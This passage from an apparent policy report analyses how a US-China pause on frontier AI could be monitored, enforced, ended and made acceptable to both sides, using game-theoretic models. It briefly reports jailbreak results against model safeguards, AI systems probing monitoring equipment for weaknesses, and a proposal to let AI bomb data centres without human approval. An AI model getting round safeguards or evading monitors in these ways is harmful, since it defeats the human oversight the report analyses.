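The leader proposes a level of monitoring, *m*, the monthly rate at which inspectors would discover cheating. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*, and each secretly decides whether to pause or advance. If inspectors discover a breakout within the response window, the compliant country restarts development and both get the racing payoff. It would carry out this threat because racing gives it a payoff of 1.0, while waiting gives it only 0.6.

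A country that attempts a breakout gains 0.7 relative to complying if it succeeds, and loses 1.5 if inspectors catch it in time. With a 32 per cent chance of detection, the expected gain (0.68 × 0.7) and the expected loss (0.32 × 1.5) are both about 0.48. If the chance is any higher, the country should expect to lose by cheating.

The chance that inspectors find nothing during a window of *w* months is e^(−mw). Deterrence therefore requires

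m × w ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383,

where 2.2 is the difference between the payoffs from breakout and racing, and 1.5 the difference between those from mutual restraint and racing. Gan calls the result, 0.383, the temptation to break out. With a window of 12 months, *m* must be at least 0.0319, a rate at which inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a cheat.

Such loose monitoring deters a government that weighs the odds as Gan does, but a government that went ahead anyway would succeed in breaking out 68 per cent of the time. To hold that figure to 10 per cent, the countries would need six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either would pay for. A leader who overestimated his own spies' ability to hide a project, or who valued control over AI more than Gan assumes, might take the chance.

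The two countries will accept monitoring only as long as the agreement leaves them better off than racing. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than racing, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. At that level of monitoring, the window has to be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. If it is shorter, any inspections strong enough to deter cheating would leave the countries worse off than racing.

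A long enough window makes cooperation possible, not certain. Even after signing, both countries would still race if each expected the other to.

### Why the window shrinks

During Gan's pause, both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, so their compute doubles every six months. The gap in their capabilities stays the same. But a follower that starts cheating a year into the pause has four times the compute it had at the beginning, so it catches up sooner than if it had cheated from the start.

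| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff from the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

Catch-up time passes 6.89 months at month 18.9. After two years, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but each country would get 0.699 from the agreement, compared with 1.0 from racing.

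Negotiators who set a fixed standard for inspections could miss this change. A standard requiring inspectors to discover any breakout within ten months would be good enough at first. A year later, the follower would need only 8.61 months to overtake the leader, so a report at ten months would come too late. Negotiators would have to tighten the standard as the pause goes on or end the pause earlier.

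How long cooperation can last depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8 instead of month 18.9. By then so little of the planned 36-month pause would be left that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin at all. A slow response also shortens cooperation, because the window covers both detection and restarting. If the leader needs one month to restart, cooperation can last until month 14.8, and if it needs two, until month 10.9.

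A pause could also last longer if the follower had to do as much safety research as the leader while both complied, and inspectors checked this along with the pause. In Gan's simulation, this requirement cuts the chance of catastrophe after a 36-month joint pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the game lowers the risk under mutual restraint from 10 per cent to 6.8 per cent and raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough and cooperation can last until month 25.5. Inspecting the safety programmes would add to the cost of monitoring, but the pause would still last longer than before if the increase were no more than 27 per cent.

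In the model, catch-up time falls only because compute grows. A cap on new data centres would therefore keep it from falling, which strengthens the case for limiting chips first.

### Rivals that are more alike

Cooperation ends sooner when the follower's own research capacity is closer to the leader's. The follower in the main example gets most of its progress from diffusion, and does as much research of its own as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would support. Gan also modelled followers that start six months behind and progress just as fast at first, but rely more on their own research, which, unlike diffusion, does not fade as they approach the leader. When diffusion's share of progress falls from 81 per cent to 61 per cent, cooperation lasts until month 8.0 instead of month 18.9. At 41 per cent, it lasts until month 2.5. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch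 up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement to start unless monitoring became cheaper.

China may be closer to these variants than to the main example. According to Davidson's essay for Forethought, in Plan A the United States has 80 per cent of the world's AI compute before the deal and China has 8 per cent, a tenth as much. If Chinese researchers used their chips as well as Americans do, China would fall between the two variants, and cooperation would last between 2.5 and 8 months.

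However, a secret project would probably not have all of a country's chips. Plan A's analysis, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, gives a median of about 0.5 per cent. That is roughly 0.6 per cent of the American share, well below the 1.7 per cent in Gan's example, so a project of that size would need more than 12 months to catch up. If inspectors also controlled new chips, the project's compute would hardly grow, so its catch-up time would hardly fall. The catch-up time therefore depends heavily on whether a country could cheat inside its declared data centres or only with chips that inspectors had never found.

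If the two countries are level when the pause begins, a country that cheats is ahead from its first day of cheating, so catch-up time is no longer a useful measure. Gan instead asks how long a lead must be to decide the contest. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement can start. If it takes 12 months, cooperation can last until month 12.4, and if it takes all 18, until month 22.8.

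When cooperation ends also depends on what each country expects from a race. If the leader would end up with 55 per cent of the control over AI instead of half, the follower gains less from the agreement and is more tempted to break it, so cooperation ends at month 10.8. With 60 per cent, it ends at month 2.9.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan's payoffs and cost of monitoring are illustrative and not based on data. When he replaced the game's mild risks with those from his own simulation, 2.3 per cent for a full joint pause and 80 per cent for a race, racing became worse for the leader than falling behind. The leader would therefore not restart even after discovering a breakout, and the follower would know this. The threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is then possible until month 10.4. With a lower starting risk, 25 per cent for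 the leader at full speed, the threat is credible from the first day, but the agreement is worth less to both countries and lasts only 0.1 months at the original cost of monitoring.

Gan also assumes that the window for a breakout by the leader stays at 12 months throughout the game. If a 12-month lead would be decisive and this window also shrank as compute grew, cooperation would end at month 12.4 instead of 18.9. The model includes only the financial cost of monitoring. It leaves out false alarms and the loss of security that Coe and Vaynman describe, both of which would make an agreement harder to keep. But it also leaves out repeated renewals, which could make cooperation easier because each country would have more future gains to lose.

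The most awkward limit is that cheating may gain the follower only a temporary lead. In the main example, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes the paused leader after 12 months. But even if the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, the leader reaches the top level first, in month 39.6, because it has far more compute and the follower no longer has anyone to learn from. Breaking out benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example for a cyberattack or a military threat. If only finishing first matters, this follower has no reason to cheat and the leader has much less to fear.

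For these reasons, the month at which cooperation ends is not a forecast. The mechanism is better supported, because two more years of compute growth shortened the window in every variant that had one to begin with.

### Plan A's five-year pause

Plan A's pause from 2035 to 2040 is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. Gan also tested a slower scenario in which progress from automated coding to expert-level AI takes 36 months and the proposed pause lasts 72. Cooperation still ended at month 19.1, or at month 27.8 with matched safety research.

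The comparison is rough, because Gan's pause begins at a lower level of capability and Plan A has different defences. Compute also grows more slowly in Plan A. Davidson quotes a supplement that puts growth between 2034 and 2040 at 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, or about 1.3-fold to 2-fold, compared with fourfold a year in Gan's model. In a variant of that model where compute doubled every three months instead of every six, cooperation ended at month 10.9, so slower growth would probably delay the end of cooperation by a year or more.

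But Plan A also narrows the gap between the two countries. Companies publish their algorithms, and by 2040 China has 20 per cent of the world's compute and the United States has 35 per cent. That world is closer to the case of near equals, in which an agreement needs more monitoring and ends sooner, than to Gan's main example.

According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the plan's co-authors puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or degrades significantly in its first ten years at about 50 per cent. If the annual risk were constant, the chance over a five-year pause would be about 29 per cent. The co-author who wrote the essay also sees a chance of about 20 per cent that a covert project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force its members to act.

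### What a country can do about a breach

In Gan's game, the only response to a breach is to restart. A country can do this without permission, and in the basic version its threat to do so is believable. But restarting returns both countries to the race they had agreed to avoid, with more chips than they had when they paused. A false alarm would have the same result.

Sanctions would be less drastic. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects breaches might lead to sanctions or referral to the UN Security Council, as they do under other treaties. The Council could not punish the United States or China, because both have a veto. Finke assumes material penalties would be minor and the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

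Even a moderate penalty could help, though. If sanctions reduced the payoff of a country caught cheating by a further 1.0 in Gan's game, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would fall from 32 to 22 per cent. The response window could then be as short as 4.4 months. This assumes the other country would accept its own losses from cutting off trade.

Plan A is meant to undo the build-up of compute if the deal fails. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo said that new data centres would ideally "get destroyed in case the deal breaks down", so that both countries return to roughly where they started. The United States would put nearly all its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the rival country. If the deal collapsed, each owner could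 wreck its own sites as it left, so that the rival could not seize them. Each country would keep some chips in "cold storage", in proportion to what it had before the deal.

If this worked, it would remove the cause of Gan's shrinking window, because a state that cheated would lose the chips accumulated during the pause. Davidson doubts it would work, for three reasons.

The first is detection. He thinks so much compute would build up in the 2030s that a project secretly breaking the pause could reach superintelligence within a week. Gan's formula requires about 1.7 findings a month for a one-week window, which is 30 times the most that either country would pay for. Millions of expert-level AI systems could also search the monitoring equipment for weaknesses.

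Then somebody has to destroy the data centres in time. A country planning a breakout could disable the shutdown devices in advance, copy its model weights to another site and send troops to defend its buildings. Destroying the data centres in time is harder when more countries are involved. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them.

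Davidson worries most about whether a government would choose to act. If the United States cheated, China could trigger the destruction of most of both countries' computing power, or it could race and both would keep theirs. The fear of retaliation that stops each side from attacking in nuclear deterrence would here stop each side from enforcing the agreement. Enforcement would also leave China further behind, since its compute would fall from half that of the United States to a tenth. Both countries would also have to destroy their chip factories and the robots able to rebuild them, which by then would mean most of the physical economy.

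Davidson suggests that governments could program reliable AI systems to bomb data centres after a breach, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also let the kind of system the agreement exists to control make a decision that could start a war. It would also contradict what Bessent said the two presidents agreed in November about human involvement in military decisions.

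The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure, short of destruction, for settling disputes. In the plan's story, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while in use, and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to ban it in both countries. The essay compares this to a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis and calls it doubtful that either government would sign a deal with such high stakes and so few rules.

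It also points out that radar can show whether a country has launched missiles, whereas a panel of experts might disagree for days about whether a training run was a breach. A country could also trigger the destruction for reasons other than a breach. For example, if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by destroying both countries' supplies. One of Plan A's authors replied that even the loosely structured version would be better than the present situation, and invited proposals for better procedures.

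The obvious improvement is to add smaller steps between a complaint and the end of the agreement. A country that suspected a breach could demand an explanation, then an urgent inspection, then the temporary shutdown of a site, and restart its own training only if the other country refused. Each step uses up part of the response window, which shrinks every year, so there is enough time for this procedure early in a pause but less later.

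### When a limit should end

A limit can end because it has achieved its purpose or because a member wants to leave early. Finke examined treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none specified conditions under which its purpose would be achieved and the whole treaty would lapse. They mostly specify how a member can leave.

Negotiators would have to agree on why they are limiting AI as well as how, because different aims imply different conditions for stopping. Finke's paper describes several such conditions.

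| Aim of the limit | Evidence that would justify relaxing it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI under human control | Proofs of what a system cannot do, or a full explanation of how it produces its outputs | Many developers consider such proofs out of reach |
| Prevent catastrophic misuse | Well-paid testers cannot get a capable model to give harmful help | Limited testing can miss weaknesses that the public soon finds |
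| Protect society from upheaval | Each state has published plans for job losses and international disruption | A plan may not work |
| End the race between developers | A single international project builds frontier AI | A state whose membership is required could keep the limit in force by staying out |
| Never build AI above some level | None | The limit would remain even if a safe method appeared |

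Testing for misuse shows how hard it is to write such a condition. In one case Finke cites, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. An agreement that accepted the first result as proof would have ended too early.

A year without serious AI accidents would be a weak condition for lifting the limit, although it might seem simpler. It would show only that the permitted systems were safe, not that the more powerful ones to follow would be. Someone who wanted to keep the limit in force could also cause an accident on purpose.

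Finke grades the possible conditions for ending a pause on how accurately they track the danger, how easily the parties can verify them, how much freedom they leave each state, and whether earlier treaties have used them. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it has little to do with whether AI has become safe. Companies could also stockpile chips and ideas for a sprint on the day the limit expires. Progress in safety and in society's readiness tracks the danger best, but nobody yet knows how to measure it.

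Finke recommends combining the two. A compute limit would run for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research and left the restrictions to the Montreal Protocol two years later. AI moves much faster than ozone depletion, so Finke would apply the restrictions from the start and postpone only the exit conditions.

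Five years is a long first term if Gan is even roughly right, because one country might stop finding the agreement worthwhile well before the organisation had finished. Yearly reviews would help by letting the two governments compare the current catch-up time with the time inspectors need, and then tighten monitoring, slow data centre construction or end the limit sooner.

### Leaving early

Finke would let a state withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He has in mind a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to match the members. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before the outsider could use a new one. Without such an outsider, he would not include a withdrawal clause.

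These clauses have a mixed record. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, arguing that the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members still do not recognise its departure. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, before the treaty expired.

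Omitting the withdrawal clause would not bind a state completely. International treaty law sometimes lets a state leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider nearing the AI frontier might qualify. A government might also refuse to sign an agreement it could not leave, or sign it and break it in secret when it wanted to get out.

Open withdrawal is much less dangerous than a secret breakout, because the other country can restart at the same time. Both then get the racing payoff of 1.0, and neither gets 3.2. But a state could begin training in secret and announce its withdrawal only once it is ahead, so inspections have to continue at full strength throughout the notice period.

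### Whether longer is better

Plan A would allow its pause to continue indefinitely if nobody had solved alignment by 2040. But *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that what people do during a slowdown matters more than its length. It puts the chance of a great future at 95 per cent after ten years of Plan A carried out well, 50 per cent after ten years of a crude compute cap with no exception for safety research, and 20 per cent with no slowdown. These figures are the guesses of one Plan A co-author, but they fit Gan's finding that an agreement lasts longer when it includes safety research.

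Each additional year of a pause also achieves less. In Gan's simulation, extending a joint pause from two years to three lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 4 percentage points, and a fourth year lowers it by only 0.8. A 50 per cent chance of breakdown over ten years amounts to about 7 per cent a year. That 7 per cent can't be compared directly with the 0.8 points, because a breakdown after three years of safety research would be less dangerous than one at the start. But if safety research stopped producing results while the chance of a breakout kept rising, a planned restart could be safer than another extension.

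## Terms that the leader and the follower could both accept

A government may refuse an agreement even if inspectors could enforce it, because the agreement would also affect which country stays ahead. If the United States and China both stopped training new models today, the United States would keep the better models and several times as many chips. Chinese negotiators would be reluctant to accept that gap, while the American side would resist any terms that narrowed it.

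### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months. The comparison runs through December 2025, when DeepSeek released V3.2. That model scored 144.6, about the same as OpenAI's o4-mini from April 2025. The confidence interval for its score, 141 to 147, covers American models released between January and July 2025, so its lag could have been anywhere from about five to ten months.

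Estimates made during 2026 vary even more. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in April the US government's AI testing centre put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. In July the Chinese company Moonshot presented Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one public ranking. The newsletter Interconnects then put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

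Chinese accounts often give the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a Stanford figure of 2.7 per cent in March, based on the Arena ranking, in which people compare two models' answers. Arena ratings work like chess ratings, so if the top models are rated around 1,500, a lead of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, and the higher-rated model would win about 56 per cent of comparisons. A margin this small could still reflect a lag of many months.

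The gap in computing power is larger. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States by October 2026 and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of seven to one. The gap is wider when compute is counted by owner instead of location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies owned more than 70 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, a ratio of about 14 to one. That count leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling alone may account for roughly a third of China's compute, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Before an agreement could fix each country's share, negotiators would have to settle how to count it.

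It is also unclear which way the ratio will move. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Europe 2031, however, assumes that China's share of the world's AI compute, measured by electrical power, will rise from 11 per cent to about 15 per cent by 2031.

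All these figures measure the gap while both countries are racing. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the gap that matters for a slowdown is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which rests on China's own chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. The second part would dry up if the American frontier stopped moving. This is why the AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to close it if the United States halted.

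### Why a deal that helps both can fail

A lower risk of catastrophe is good for both countries, and the games earlier in this report treat each side as caring only about its own payoff. The political scientist Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), argued that states also fear what a partner might later do with a larger share of the gains. He wrote a state's satisfaction with a deal as

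U = V − k(W − V),

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's and k is its sensitivity to the difference. If k is zero, the state accepts any deal that helps it. If k is large, it will turn down a deal that helps it whenever the partner gets enough more.

Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) examines when such a fear makes sense. In his model, two states first cooperate, and the one that gains more is then more likely to win if it attacks the other. If the expected losses from fighting are low enough to make an attack tempting, unequal deals collapse. If those losses are too high, states accept unequal deals because the partner cannot use its larger share against them.

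Powell's result suggests that k depends on what an AI lead can do. A seven-month lead in finding software flaws could let one country into the other's power grid before anyone there had repaired the flaws, while the same lead in translation threatens nobody. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun.

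### Three places to stop

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead with seven times the compute, and the follower would need 12 months to catch up if the leader halted. Both could stop at their current levels. They could also agree on a shared ceiling, such as the level the leader would reach in another year. Or the leader could stop now, and the follower could stop once it catches up.

| Terms | Leader stops | Follower stops | Gap after one year | Gap after two years |
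|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Now | Now | 7 months | 7 months |
| Common ceiling | After 12 months | After about 24 months | 7 months | None |
| Catch up, then stop | Now | After about 12 months | None | None |

The table below shows how relative gains could affect the choice between the deals. It uses invented numbers for each country's gain from each deal, compared with racing. Both countries gain from every deal, and the last two columns apply Grieco's formula with k equal to 1.

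| Terms | Leader's gain | Follower's gain | Leader's satisfaction | Follower's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 9 | 4 | 14 | −1 |
| Common ceiling | 7 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Catch up, then stop | 4 | 9 | −1 | 14 |

The follower would refuse the freeze and the leader would refuse to wait, even though each would be better off than in a race. The common ceiling is the only arrangement both would accept, but it too would fail if the follower's k were above 6.

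China has the clearest reason to object to a freeze. It would stay seven months behind while the agreement lasted, and when the limit ended the United States would resume with both the lead and more chips. Researchers at Fudan University, writing about chips and safety rules, see Washington's debate as still governed by the aim of keeping American dominance and preventing China from catching up. That suspicion would apply even more strongly to a freeze. A commentary that China's state broadcaster published before the September talks suggests a similar suspicion, since it demanded that the Americans separate real threats from mere competition. A freeze would also disappoint some Americans. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, well above the seven that a freeze would fix in place.

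Letting China catch up would meet more resistance in Washington. Treasury Secretary Bessent, as quoted by Fudan University, has called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead. A practical objection is that the follower would have to stop as soon as it drew level, when the leader would have no margin left to respond if it didn't. Gan's model also suggests that near-equals need tighter monitoring. While catching up, the follower would be doing all the frontier development, perhaps with weaker precautions. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

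The common ceiling divides the gains more evenly because the leader keeps its advantage for a while and then loses it. The height of the ceiling determines how long the advantage lasts. If the two governments set it at the leader's present level, the leader would stop at once and wait for the follower. If they set it five years of progress above that, the leader would stay ahead for nearly all of that time. Washington would therefore accept a higher ceiling more readily, but it would increase the risk for everybody, since both countries would build more dangerous systems before stopping. People who think today's models are already close to the danger would object for that reason.

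If both countries' models were held to the same ceiling, the leader could still run seven times as many copies. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that as AI improves, more compute means more AI researchers and more AI workers across the economy and, if necessary, in the armed forces. This advantage should make a common ceiling easier for the United States to accept and harder for China, which might also ask for a limit on data centres.

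States have agreed before to arms limits that kept them unequal. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to Britain and the United States. In return, both promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made it harder for their larger fleets to fight near Japan. Powell's model would predict such a trade, because Japan could accept a smaller fleet once the larger ones were less of a threat. But Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

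### Whether a bigger lead helps the talks

Anthropic published its paper on 14 May 2026, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Beijing. The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has tightened export controls and stopped most distillation, and it leads China by 12 to 24 months. In the other, it has left the loopholes open and China is only a few months behind. Anthropic thinks the close race would be worse for safety too, because companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to regulate. The company supports safety talks with Chinese experts but expects them to go best when the United States has a large lead.

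Two months later Anthropic endorsed coordinated pacing. The two positions are compatible if the purpose of a lead is to let the leader slow down. A country 18 months ahead could slow down for a year and still be in front, while one three months ahead could hardly slow down at all. But the paper describes a lead that keeps growing, and it doesn't specify how large the lead should be before the United States begins to slow down. Tighter controls would also hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, which doesn't make the argument for them wrong but is a reason to want support for it from people with less at stake.

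Bessent similarly said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that China was interested in guardrails because of that lead. Fudan University reports that he also planned to put American values into AI rules and then "roll those out to the world". To a Chinese reader, that sounds like an offer to join an American system.

*Before parity*, a China Books Review essay from the month before the Beijing summit, argues the opposite. It compares China to the Soviet Union and predicts that no credible conversation on control will be possible until Beijing has comparable capabilities. The nuclear record partly supports this. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, and first accepted limits on its missile launchers in 1972, when the two arsenals were roughly equal. But dozens of countries without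 nuclear weapons accepted permanent inequality under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in exchange for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. Few of them had been racing for the bomb, so China is closer to the Soviet case.

A larger American lead would give China reasons both to sign and to refuse. Racing would look less promising, so China should accept worse terms to avoid it. But China would also have less reason to believe that the United States would keep holding back, and more reason to turn to sabotage, as China Books Review warns. Meanwhile, a leader that expected to win might lose interest in a deal. Events since then fit both views. China agreed to talk within weeks of the Mythos announcement, when it had just learned how far behind it might be, but the talks have produced no limit on development. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called on both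 countries to pace AI, but Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, found both presidents uninterested and possibly hostile to the idea.

*Before parity* proposes a rule for the period before China catches up, rather than concluding that the United States should wait. If a new model crossed an agreed threshold above the current state of the art, its country would observe a "defensive catch-up period" so that others could repair the weaknesses the model can exploit. Beijing would promise the same restraint if one of its models moved ahead. Defenders can repair a lot in a few months. With early access to Mythos, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic.

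This rule binds whichever country is in front, so China gives up nothing by promising to follow it until China leads. China can therefore make the promise easily, and Americans can dismiss it for the same reason. The rule also restrains how a country uses and releases a model, not how fast it trains the next one, so it would contribute to a slowdown mainly indirectly. If the leader cannot exploit its lead before the follower has repaired its defences, the follower has less to fear from being behind and can more easily accept a freeze or a ceiling.

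### Starting at home

The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States need not wait for agreement on any of these terms. Its Plan A puts an international deal before serious domestic regulation, but in the weeks after publishing it, the project proposed that it might be better to begin with American limits and extend them abroad. Officials would learn how to run such a system whether or not China followed. The project adds that American companies cannot yet keep out a determined foreign state, so racing to superhuman AI could give China the technology almost immediately. Slowing down and improving security might even leave the United States with a larger lead at the level that matters most.

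The project estimates that domestic limits can gain only a year or so but are much quicker to arrange than an international agreement. The American government could choose its own auditors without asking the Chinese government, whereas an early international pause might need cruder methods, such as switching off most of both countries' AI chips for a time. The project's members disagree about whether to slow down hard now, but they all favour testing milder measures, such as requiring companies to devote 5 to 20 per cent of their compute to safety research and publish the results.

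The main worry is that China would catch up. Gan found that some forms of domestic pacing raise the total risk because the follower uses the time to close the gap. Parrack replies that the American edge is mainly in compute, about nine times China's, which turns increasingly into speed as AI takes over research, so the US may lose little by pacing. One strong objection Parrack considers is that China might pool its chips while American companies could not. If five American companies shared their country's compute equally, each would have less than twice as much as a single Chinese project that had all of China's.

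Domestic limits would also change the terms of any later deal. In the seven-month example, a simple version of Gan's formula implies that a six-month halt by the United States alone would shrink the gap to about two and a half months. China would find a freeze far more acceptable after that. But the United States would have lost most of its lead before the talks began, and China would have had a reason to delay them. The United States could limit both problems by announcing in advance how long it would hold back alone and what Chinese step would extend the period. Schaeffer and tilmanr also want American companies to slow down if no deal is possible, but they would first make it harder for China to learn from American models.

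### What the two sides could trade

If no stopping point suits both countries, one could offer the other something in return for accepting it. Chips are the obvious thing to offer. The Fudan researchers call them the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity, and the quantities are large. Fudan University notes that in May the US Commerce Department reportedly allowed around ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025. The full 750,000 H200s would have added more than a third to that total.

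Nvidia had delivered none of the chips by late May. Part of the sales revenue would go to the US government, and the chips would have to pass through the United States for testing, which made Chinese officials fear tampering. The two governments also see the trade differently. An American official who lifts a restriction expects something in return. The Fudan researchers describe "conditional approval" as no substitute for fair market access, so in their view the United States would be demanding a concession for access it should never have withheld. It is also uncertain how much China wants the chips. Trump said China had chosen to develop its own, and Chinese designs made up more than 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025.

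Offering chips in exchange for restraint is also risky, because a country would need them to break the agreement. The United States could reduce this danger by selling only to data centres under inspection, or by letting Chinese companies rent chips in other countries. An owner can cut off access to rented chips after a breach but cannot take back chips it has sold. China would dislike renting because it does not want to depend on computing power that a rival could switch off. Rather than make renting easier, the United States tightened its rules in November on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

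Access to models might be easier to control. China Books Review suggests letting an agreed list of important Chinese companies use Mythos to look for flaws in their own software, in exchange for Chinese restraint. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests, with a cap on how much the model could process. China would get much of the defensive benefit of the stronger model without getting the model itself. But its companies would have to show their code to American engineers, who would learn where the weak points were. Beijing might prefer to have its own engineers run the model in a sealed room in a third country, but the Americans would have to be sure that nobody would copy it.

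China also has something to offer. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. A promise to stop would protect the leader's investment, though it will be worth less if American companies learn to block the practice themselves. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation partly because they think it is relatively fixable.

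Shared safety research raises the fewest worries about relative gains, because a method that keeps one country's AI under control protects the other country too. Under the AI Futures Project's domestic scheme, American companies would eventually devote about a quarter of their compute to safety work and publish nearly all the code and results. Chinese developers could then use the work without negotiating for it. That would be good for safety, but the United States could not offer the research as a reward for signing an agreement.

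### Countries that supply or house the chips

The United States could not deliver a bargain over chips by itself, because the supply chain runs through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The US House Foreign Affairs Committee has advanced a bill to bring allies' controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones. These countries would have to agree both to relax the controls as a reward for China and to reimpose them after a breach. Their companies make money from chip sales worldwide, so they would gain from looser controls and lose from a cap on production. Some of these countries could also change the ratio of Chinese to American compute, on which the terms rest, even if both parties kept their word. South Korea could do so, for example, because foreign memory makes a large difference to Huawei's projected output in 2028.

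Other countries matter because companies could move work there to avoid the agreement's limits. Alibaba and ByteDance already train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to press reports that Anthropic cites. Europe 2031 forecasts that the world will have 370 gigawatts of AI compute by 2031, with around 11 per cent of it outside the United States, China and Europe. That share would be about 41 gigawatts, more than the whole world had at the start of 2026. A limit that applied only inside American and Chinese borders would leave both countries free to use all of it. The two governments could instead count each training run against the limit of the country whose company orders it, wherever the chips are, but they would then need records from the host country.

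A host may not want to provide them. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A country that profits from displaced work would want compensation for turning it away, perhaps guaranteed access to the best permitted models or a share of the new data centres that the agreement allows. It might also ask for a vote on the limit. Washington and Beijing would be reluctant to give it one, since a limit that suited them both could still leave every other country permanently behind.

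## What kind of body could run such an agreement

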